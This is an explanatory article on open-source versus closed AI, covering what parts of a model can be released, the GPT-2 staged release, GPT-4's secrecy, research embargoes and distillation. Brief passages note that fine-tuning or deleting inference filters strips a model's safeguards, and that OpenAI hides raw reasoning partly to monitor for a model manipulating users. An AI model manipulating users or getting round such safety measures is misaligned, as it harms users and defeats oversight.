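# Open-source AI and the pressure to restrict access to new architectures and techniques

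## What can be released and what can be kept back

Open-source artificial intelligence is AI that anyone may use, study, change and pass on. The idea comes from software, where publishing a program's source code gives other programmers nearly everything they need. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has more parts, and its developer can publish some and keep back others. Companies, researchers and governments have argued about which parts to publish since 2019, when OpenAI held back a language model for fear of misuse. The argument covers both finished models and the designs and techniques used to make them, and a restriction that works for a model may do nothing to contain a technique.

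### The parts of a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that start random. Training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the predictions. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts the components of a model into datasets, code and weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists what a person can do with each component.

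K2-Horizon, a family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi, is a good example because IFM published almost every part. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), IFM trained the largest model, which has 375 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, much of it synthetic (generated by other models). Someone who has the data can search it for bias or copyrighted books. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) therefore counts training data among the parts that help outsiders analyse a model's risks, and adds that nobody can replicate the same model without it.

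Training code turns the data into weights. A person with the code and the data can rebuild a model from scratch if they can pay for the computing. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model backed by the South Korean government, whose main training run was planned around 512 Nvidia B200 chips working for about 70 days, or roughly 860,000 chip-hours.

A model's architecture is its design: how many layers it has, how they connect, and how each token draws on the tokens before it. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers. Nearly all of them use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few. In this model, each token passes through 8 experts out of 192, plus one that every token uses, so processing a token uses only about 23 billion of the 375 billion weights. Other developers can't run the model with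 only its architecture, but they can learn from it how to build similar models.

The training recipe is harder to pin down. It covers the mix of data, the order of the training stages, the size of each adjustment to the weights, and much experience of what goes wrong. When IFM tried its standard mathematics training on its smallest model, the model's answers lost their variety, and the team had to alternate between mathematics and coding instead. A competitor who knows this can skip the failed experiment. Seger and colleagues similarly note that a developer who already has good numerical settings avoids a search that takes a lot of computing, and gets a better model for the same amount of computing. They also list tacit knowledge, the know-how that only certain engineers inside a laboratory have, as a separate component, and consider it sometimes necessary for training advanced models.

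All of this effort produces the weights, a long list of numbers that takes up 758 gigabytes for the largest K2-Horizon model. The weights are useless without the architecture, but anyone who has both can run the model or fine-tune it (continue its training on a small set of new examples) for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* puts the time needed to adapt a general-purpose model to a special task at hours on a single high-end chip. The original training takes months on hundreds of chips, and this difference explains why so much of the policy debate has centred on weights.

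Paris and Rismani (2025) point out in *When Openness Fails* that a licence to modify a model is little use to people who cannot afford the chips or whose country cannot import them. The largest open models need data-centre servers just to run.

Inference code feeds a user's text through the model and collects the answer. Developers often build safety filters into this code, and anyone who runs their own copy can delete them.

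Finally, customers of a closed model receive only its outputs. These are still valuable to a competitor, who can use them for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on what another (the teacher) produces. In the textbook version, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Training reduces the sum, over all tokens w, of p_T(w) · log(p_T(w) / p_S(w)), where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to w. The sum is zero when the two agree exactly. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can compute p_T.

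A paying customer usually sees only finished text, so a distiller sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to reproduce the answers. Each answer carries less information than the full set of probabilities would, but the student still learns a lot of skill from them. The student can have a completely different architecture, and its maker learns nothing about how the teacher was trained. Laboratories also routinely use distillation in their own work. For example, IFM finished its smallest model by distilling several teachers into it.

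### Open-source, open-weight and closed models

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must therefore release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself can stay private, but a developer who cannot share some of it must describe where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also say where others can get any data that is public or for sale.

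The concession on data annoyed people who wanted a stricter standard. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, argues that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets companies hide it makes no sense. OSI answers that open-source AI should also exist in fields where data cannot legally be shared. Schneier is right about reproduction, since nobody can recreate a dataset exactly from a description of it, but the comparison with source code is looser than he suggests. Basdevant and colleagues ask whether people need the dataset or the model itself to make changes. Most people who adapt a model fine-tune its weights without using the original data.

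Few developers meet even OSI's version. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, examined 16 notable releases for a September 2026 survey and found that none included the full data recipe that OSI requires, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

The open-source release of the K2-Horizon model includes 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights from different points in training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. For the later training stages, IFM published programs that regenerate the data instead of the data itself. IFM also released material in stages. In the model card for *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, it offered the final weights and promised the data and training code for later. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, had already published the data, code, checkpoints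 and logs for *Olmo 3* (2025), a smaller family of models.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. Its model card names the main components of its architecture, but NVIDIA, which also offers the model, lists the size of the training data and the methods Moonshot used to collect and label it as "Undisclosed". Outsiders can therefore run, inspect and modify K3, but they cannot recreate it. Fine-tuning is enough to remove a model's safeguards, so the Open Source Initiative understates its effect when it complains that open weights restrict outside contributors to "superficial fine-tuning".

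Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models for download or discloses the data and techniques behind them. OpenAI has made exceptions, including two open-weight models in August 2025. Closed models vary in what outsiders can do with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that people can use only through a company's app, models that programmers can call from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and models that customers can also fine-tune on the company's servers.

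### What one part reveals about another

A weights file consists of labelled grids of numbers. The grids show how many layers the model has and how large they are, and running the model requires software that specifies what to do with each grid. A developer who publishes weights that other people can run has therefore also published the architecture, even without a paper. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and put the weights and configuration file online ten days later, which let researchers inspect the design directly. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares that design with predictions, registered before the release, about how new models would find information in long texts.

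Releasing a model's weights does not reveal how the model was trained. Nobody can tell from K3's weights which data Moonshot used, in what order, or what it tried and abandoned. Moonshot decided separately to publish a technical report.

A developer can also share an architecture, and let others understand how a model works, without releasing the trained model, as White, Haddad and colleagues (2024) note in *The Model Openness Framework*. Google did this with Flamingo, a model that handles images and text. Bengio and colleagues class Flamingo as fully closed because outsiders cannot use it at all, but Google's researchers described its design in a 2022 paper, and an outside group used that description to build an open imitation, OpenFlamingo. A company that only sells access releases neither its weights nor its methods, though its customers can distil the model.

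A company or government that wants to keep an architecture secret must keep the weights closed for every model that uses it, including small ones. A developer could try to avoid this by shipping encrypted weights on locked hardware, but users could not modify such a model, so it would be open-weight in name only. It is more practical to build the public model on an older design and run the new one only on the company's own servers. Even with closed weights, the architecture may still become known, because employees publish papers and change jobs.

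### Why nobody can take a release back

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their servers, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users. A determined person can still get the model by finding one surviving copy. Copies are easy to keep. The weights of Moonshot AI's K3, for example, total about 1.6 terabytes (96 files of roughly 17 gigabytes each), which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

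The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and cannot make anyone install it. Some users prefer to have that choice. AI Central describes how Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, so every application built on them had to switch or stop working. People who run downloaded weights on their own machines are not forced to switch.

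Withdrawing a paper does not take back the method it describes, because engineers who have read it can remember the method and build it into their next model. The A.X K2 team chose the number of attention heads in its model (the units that determine which earlier tokens matter) partly based on findings Moonshot published in 2025. IFM took the depth, width and attention layout of three K2-Horizon models from Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and followed a published DeepSeek design for its expert layers.

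Methods also spread more slowly than weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can use a downloaded model the same day, while a method is useful only to people with the skill, data and chips to train a model with it. In the long run the method may matter more. Weights don't improve without further training, and newer models overtake them, but a good method can be used in those newer models and can reduce the computing that everyone needs. Other researchers may also discover the method independently, so keeping it secret probably only delays its spread, and the developer cannot know for how long.

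### Who can restrict what

The developer has the most control, nearly all of it before release. It can keep a model closed, publish it in stages, or give selected researchers access under conditions. It must also guard what it keeps, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. After release, the developer's only means of control is its licence. Moonshot AI wrote its own for K3, the *Kimi K3 License* (2026), which covers the weights, configuration files and code. Such terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users used the models for military purposes.

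Hosting companies can take down models and code, and cloud companies can refuse to run a model or rent chips to a particular customer. Governments can require tests before a release, or require a licence before anyone transfers weights or technical knowledge abroad (an export control). They can also restrict access to chips, which limits what people can do with weights they already have. But a government's orders bind only people and companies within its reach, and US courts rarely let the government forbid publication in advance.

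| Part | What the developer can do | What a hosting or cloud company can do | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Keep it private, or describe it without sharing it | Take down public copies | Limit sharing through copyright and privacy law |
| Training code and recipe | Withhold them and bind staff to secrecy | Take down public code | Control exports of code and know-how |
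| Architecture | Withhold papers and keep the weights closed | Very little once people know the design | Control exports, which works only while the weights stay closed |
| Weights | Keep them closed, release in stages, or set licence terms | Take down copies or refuse to run the model | Control exports or require tests before release |
| Inference code | Withhold it, or publish it with safety filters | Take down public code or add its own filters | Require safeguards from companies that run the model |
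| Outputs | Limit queries, ban accounts, and forbid distillation in the terms of use | Cut off customers | Restrict who may buy access |

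## 2017 to 2022: the first arguments for publishing less

In June 2017 a team of mostly Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the architecture that nearly all large language models still use. Anyone who read the paper could build on the design, and a year later OpenAI used it for its first language model, GPT.

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. The companies allowed this in their own interest, because the best young researchers wanted to make a name for themselves and a laboratory that forbade publication would have struggled to hire them. The inventor of an idea also kept a head start after publishing it, since rivals needed time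 to copy it. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that researchers usually shared trained models too.

### Bostrom on openness and the race to advanced AI

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, knew of no earlier academic work on whether this openness was good for the world. His paper mainly concerns algorithms and source code and hardly mentions trained weights. He thought openness was clearly good in the short term, because free code lets more people use existing techniques, and he expected the economic gains to outweigh harms such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. He was less sure about the medium term. Requiring everyone to publish might reduce research spending, because companies would profit less from their own ideas, but a single laboratory that chose to publish more would probably speed up progress.

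For the long term, Bostrom considered AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything. Faster progress would leave less time to solve what he called the control problem, how to make such a system do what its designers intend. He thought the speedup would be modest, and partly welcome to people alive today, since almost 1% of them die each year and AI might save some if it arrived sooner.

Competition worried him more. If every developer has the same algorithms, only chips and data separate them, so more developers stay close to the leader. Suppose a safety mechanism needs six months of work after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead will fall behind any rival that skips it. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one will skip it. The same problem arises if the safety mechanism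 makes the system slower.

Others feared the opposite outcome, in which one company gets so far ahead that it can impose its own values on everyone. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that this fear was common and that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness. Elon Musk had given the fear as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom agreed that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he also thought that a world with many independent AI powers would find it harder to coordinate to prevent catastrophe. He still wanted developers to be open about their goals, plans and safety techniques. He suggested that outsiders can help most with safety, because developers deceive themselves about it more easily than about performance, which they can test.

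Bostrom also considered a compromise, in which a developer publishes freely at first and stops when the technology becomes dangerous. The early publications would do little harm, since their ideas would have spread by that point anyway. But a developer who can stop at any time has not really committed to sharing anything. He called his analysis tentative, and it assumes that a developer with a comfortable lead would use it to work on safety.

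### OpenAI and MIRI announce a change

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, said that the company still published most of its research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. OpenAI also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter did not say what kind of result would be too dangerous to publish.

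The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small California non-profit working on AI safety theory, went further that November. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) announced that most results would stay inside the institute unless its staff specifically decided to release them.

One of his reasons was that the understanding MIRI needed to aim a powerful AI at a chosen goal, such as a better grasp of optimisation, might also help someone build a more powerful AI. Soares thought MIRI could safely publish a discovery like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds and makes a computation more trustworthy without making it faster. Probability theory was his example of a riskier discovery. It cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it. Soares thought it very hard to predict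 what a new idea would lead to, so he favoured long delays before publishing.

Soares also had practical reasons for publishing less. Writing for outsiders took time, and few of them used MIRI's results. Staff also said they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to check each idea for dangerous uses first. Soares expected the policy to substantially hurt recruitment and fundraising and reduce feedback. His evidence that secrecy helped was the impressions of MIRI's own staff, and the policy made it harder for anyone else to judge the work.

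### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI first withheld a language model, GPT-2, on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained to predict the next word on text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text, although only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would withhold the weights, training code and dataset because people might use the model for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, so the design was public from the first day.

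OpenAI knew some researchers could rebuild the full GPT-2 model. It hoped to limit who would do so first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. Howard described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Some thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, defended the decision and argued that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people would misuse their models.

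In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and looking for harm after each one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is the company's report on the process.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | Published the technical paper and code for generating text |
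| May | 355 million weights | Published sample outputs from all four versions and began sharing the two largest with research partners |
| 20 August | 774 million weights | Named four research partners and published a legal agreement that others could use to share models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion weights | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI justified the May release partly by saying that many groups could already train a model of that size. This was an early form of the argument about marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do without it.

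The partners tested how persuasive and how adaptable the model was. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, people gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist propaganda. OpenAI also looked for actual misuse and found some discussion of spam and phishing, but no case of anyone doing it.

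Outsiders tried to reproduce GPT-2 before OpenAI reached the last stage of its release. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who had never worked with transformers, described his attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019). It took about 200 hours of his time, €600–800 of his money and a week on chips that Google lent him for free. OpenAI had not published its training code, so he had to guess some of the settings and how to join the training documents. He planned to release the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but in the end he held them back.

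Two master's students at Brown University did release theirs, in August. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) estimates the computing cost at about $50,000. The students reused code and settings from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, and rebuilt the dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. Withholding the weights had therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. The cost kept falling, and by May 2024 a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, 2024).

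The episode was a reasonable test of whether a company could delay a release and persuade others to cooperate. Several groups did cooperate. Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and Grover's developers and the Israeli company AI21 Labs initially withheld their largest models.

The GPT-2 release was a poor test of whether the delay prevented any harm. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or people may have misused it without OpenAI noticing. The company's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which is too low to be reliable when most text is written by humans. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts on a website come from GPT-2, and that the detector catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the human posts. Of the 590 posts flagged, 495 would be human. OpenAI thought that a usable detector would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. Jack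 Clark, who helped write the original announcement, later became more cautious. In a 2024 retrospective that Willison quotes, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify policies in the present.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute drew comparisons with computer security. OpenAI called its delay "responsible disclosure", the term for warning a software company about a flaw before telling the public. Grover's developers said defenders need to study an attack to stop it. One of the Brown students pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before going public. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that the comparison holds. Their framework compares how useful a publication is to people who want to cause harm with how useful it is to people who want to prevent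 it. It leaves out the other benefits of open science, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to publish.

In one of their examples, criminals committed fraud by using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. A laboratory that found a better way to copy voices would have to decide whether to publish it.

Shevlane and Dafoe would first ask whether attackers would get the method anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. An intelligence agency probably could, but a gang of fraudsters probably couldn't. Researchers often use the excuse that another laboratory might be about to publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and tell researchers to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

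The next question in the framework is whether attackers could use the publication. They would have to find it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, such as data, chips and skill. Publishing a defence can help them too, because they can train a fake voice against a published detector until it passes. Publication most helps people who can apply a method but could not have invented it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This range differs for each part of a release. A new idea is most useful to very capable groups, code helps less capable ones, and weights help people who can't afford the training. Our fraudsters might get nothing from a paper but could commit their fraud with a model they downloaded.

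The framework also starts with what defenders would know without the publication. Banks that already know about fake voices don't need another warning. The next questions are how many more people would work on a defence and whether a good one exists. Shevlane and Dafoe are pessimistic about defences against fake voices. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. A detector would have to monitor calls, use a lot of computing power and sometimes flag genuine conversations. Finally, a defence has to be widely adopted. Companies could call back on a known number before sending money, but each would have to adopt the rule and train its staff. Releasing the weights would therefore probably help fraudsters more than their victims, while the balance is less clear for a paper without code or weights.

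Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers can also find many flaws without help, so keeping them secret gives less protection. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time. They think AI misuse is often more like the lock problem, because AI imitates people and so exploits social habits that change slowly.

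One paper tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. It supports this with examples but no measurements, so it is hard to say how large the fraction is. The argument is also weaker for AI that finds software flaws, since the software's owners can patch them.

### GPT-3 and structured access

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI never released them. From June, customers could apply to use the model through an API. OpenAI said that selling access would pay for research, that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse.

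The commercial reason for the API made people suspicious of the safety reason. OpenAI had created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* recounts. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that some observers connected the new secrecy with the models' new commercial value. Safety and profit both favoured an API, so the decision alone can't show which mattered more. Björkegren also dates secrecy about training methods to GPT-3, which is a little early, since OpenAI's paper on that model still gave its dimensions and the mix of its training data.

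In 2022 Shevlane argued for an alternative to open release, which he named structured access. The developer keeps the weights, and so keeps control of the model, but lets others use it under conditions and watches for misuse. OpenAI had already done something similar when it shared the unreleased GPT-2 with its research partners. The disadvantage is that the developer decides who may study its model and how closely, and researchers who need the weights can do little with an API.

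Some of those researchers trained replacements. Leahy, who had held back his copy of GPT-2, helped found a volunteer group called EleutherAI in July 2020. The group used donated computing to train GPT-J, which had 6 billion weights, and GPT-NeoX, which had 20 billion. It released them in June 2021 and February 2022. Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers that used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, which had 176 billion weights. BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022, more than two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The Brown students had needed only six months to match the size of GPT-2. OpenAI had described the architecture of both models, so the longer wait came mostly from the cost of the chips and the difficulty of training at that scale.

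## From 2023: leading companies stop describing how their models work

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but described the design well enough for volunteers to build similar models. When it launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it withheld the design and training method too. Google had tightened its rules on publishing a month earlier. By early 2024, most of the leading American companies said little about how their best models worked.

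### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer-style model trained to predict the next token, using public data, such as web pages, and data that OpenAI licensed. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model on human feedback, which means that people rated its answers and further training made the kinds they preferred more likely. The report gives no other details of the architecture, including the number of weights, and omits the chips, the amount of computing, the dataset's make-up and the training method. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons.

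OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model in 2023, so anyone who wanted to copy it would have had to guess how big it was. OpenAI had published more about GPT-2, and Connor Leahy had to guess only a few training settings when he copied that model in 2019.

OpenAI did describe one piece of research in some detail. A run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat, so the company wanted to know in advance how well the model would do. It trained small models with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing and fitted a curve to their results:

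L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, and L is the final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text (in this case OpenAI's own code). The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. The curve predicted GPT-4's loss accurately. But OpenAI didn't publish the values of a, b and c, and it scaled the graph so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Competitors could learn that such forecasts work, which might encourage them to pay for a large training run, but they couldn't calculate how much compute GPT-4 took or how efficiently OpenAI had used it.

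*With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, said OpenAI was secretive mainly because the field was competitive and it didn't want rivals to replicate GPT-4 quickly. He expected safety to become a reason for limiting such information later, when models could easily do serious harm. His answer is good evidence of OpenAI's motive, because a company that had promised openness at its founding gained nothing by admitting that it was protecting its business. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained, almost accurately, that OpenAI had written 98 pages without disclosing anything about the contents of its training data.

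OpenAI said it would share more technical details with some outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

### Google and Google DeepMind hold back papers

In February 2023 Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, told his staff that they could publish their work only after Google had turned it into a product. Until then, Dean had run the department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, according to a *Washington Post* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, which uses Google's transformer architecture, three months before the change.

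A rule like this gives Google a head start on every idea it uses, but it leaves unclear what happens to an idea that never gets into a product. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) describes how other people developed one such idea. IBM conceived RISC, a simpler kind of computer processor, in 1975 but set it aside because it had no business use. Researchers at Berkeley found out about it five years later and developed it with government money, and practically every smartphone now contains a RISC-based processor.

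By February 2024, when Albergotti was writing, the top AI companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. When he asked the chief executive of one major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive reacted as if the question were crazy. Google had shared little about the inner workings of its Gemini models. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was the exception, releasing its Llama models and publishing much of its research.

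Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind in April 2023. Two years later the *Financial Times*, which had interviewed seven current and former research scientists, reported that the combined laboratory had made publishing even harder. According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind embargoed "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies. DeepMind did not deny the change, so the account is probably right in outline, even though it rests on a few interviews.

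Three former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind was also reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look bad next to other models. Protecting commercial methods can't explain this reluctance, because such results wouldn't reveal a technique to competitors. They would be useful to customers and safety researchers.

The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation. A six-month embargo shouldn't do much damage by itself if DeepMind then publishes the paper in full. The internal vetting matters more, since it can permanently block a paper without anyone outside the company knowing it existed.

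### OpenAI hides its models' reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and can correct mistakes or change its approach along the way. OpenAI said it had trained the model to do this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, but it did not publish the details. It also hid the raw reasoning and showed users only a summary, although customers paid for the hidden tokens.

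OpenAI gave a safety reason and a commercial one in its announcement. The company wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of problems such as the model trying to manipulate a user. This works only if OpenAI doesn't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, so the text may contain things a company would rather not show to customers. OpenAI also listed competitive advantage among the factors it had weighed.

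The commercial worry is distillation, which means training a student model on another model's output. Suppose the answer to a mathematics problem is three tokens long and the reasoning that led to it takes 3,000. A student trained on the answer alone must find the method itself. With the reasoning as well, it has about a thousand times as much text to learn from and can imitate each step. A short summary provides some of the reasoning but leaves out most of the false starts and corrections.

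The safety reason is real, but it doesn't require hiding the raw reasoning from everyone. OpenAI could have shown it to selected researchers under an agreement, as it did with the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019. The secret also didn't last long. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model, whose raw reasoning anyone could read.

### Why secrecy pays

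Patents are meant to make publishing safe by letting an inventor who discloses an idea stop others from using it, usually for 20 years from the date of filing. Google holds US patents on the transformer, yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and nearly every other developer build on the design, and Google is not known to have sued any of them over it.

AI techniques are hard to protect with patents, partly because US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), judges have thrown out many software patents for this reason. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), an appeals court rejected patents that only applied standard machine learning to a new kind of data. A patent on an improvement to a model has a better chance in court but would be hard to enforce. Outsiders cannot see how a company trained a closed model, so the patent's owner may never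 find out that a rival is using the method. The patent office also normally publishes the application after 18 months, so competitors can read it.

A company that keeps a method secret avoids this, and trade-secret law lets it sue people who steal documents or code, but not a rival that discovers the method independently. The company also can't do much about what departing employees remember, especially in California, where contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor are mostly void.

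Employees often leave these companies. All eight people who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by the end of 2023. One of them, Noam Shazeer, came back to help lead Gemini and then left for OpenAI in June 2026. Nolan reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

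This movement of staff gives companies a reason to tell fewer employees how a model works. It also limits what they gain by not publishing. If three out of five departing employees join one of three direct competitors, those competitors will probably learn about an important method before long, while universities and small companies, which can't match the salaries, may not. Secrecy would then hold back the leader's closest rivals less than everyone else.

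Investors don't seem to mind when AI companies publish little. Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis (2026), in *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, counted the papers led by 317 AI companies worth more than $1 billion each. Herald Business reports that the correlation between a company's valuation and its number of papers was 0.017, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable medical research, had earlier raised the same concern about Theranos, a blood-testing company that reached a valuation of $9 billion without a peer-reviewed paper to support its technology and turned out to be a fraud.

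The correlation can't show whether publishing papers helps a start-up reach a $1 billion valuation, because every company in the sample had already reached it. The evidence is also weaker because many AI companies build products on other people's models and may have no new method to publish. The correlation does suggest that an already valuable company won't lose much of its value if it stops publishing.

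### Why some companies still publish

Bostrom argued in 2017 that companies had to let researchers publish to be able to hire them. DeepMind's recent hiring troubles seem to test this argument. According to Zeki, DeepMind made 49% of the hires for research and advanced engineering jobs in its home region (Europe, Africa and the Middle East) in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, it went from hiring about 12 such people for each one who left to hiring about two. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have contributed to the decline, since the two coincided.

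But Anthropic, which also keeps capabilities research to itself, hired 22 people for every one it lost in 2025 and was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. The current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan mentioned large cash offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Some had joined for open-ended research and resented being told to build products for Google. Some researchers may well have left because they wanted to publish, and several well-known ones founded their own companies. Still, money and the chance to work on the strongest models seem to have replaced publication as the main attraction overall.

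Companies that earn their money from something other than selling access to models can gain by publishing. Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use to train and run their models, so it gains customers when more people know how to build models. It has released its Nemotron language models along with much of their training data and many details of how it trained them. Cloud companies also benefit, because people who download a large open-weight model usually have to rent computers to run it. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models, so by publishing they would give away what they sell.

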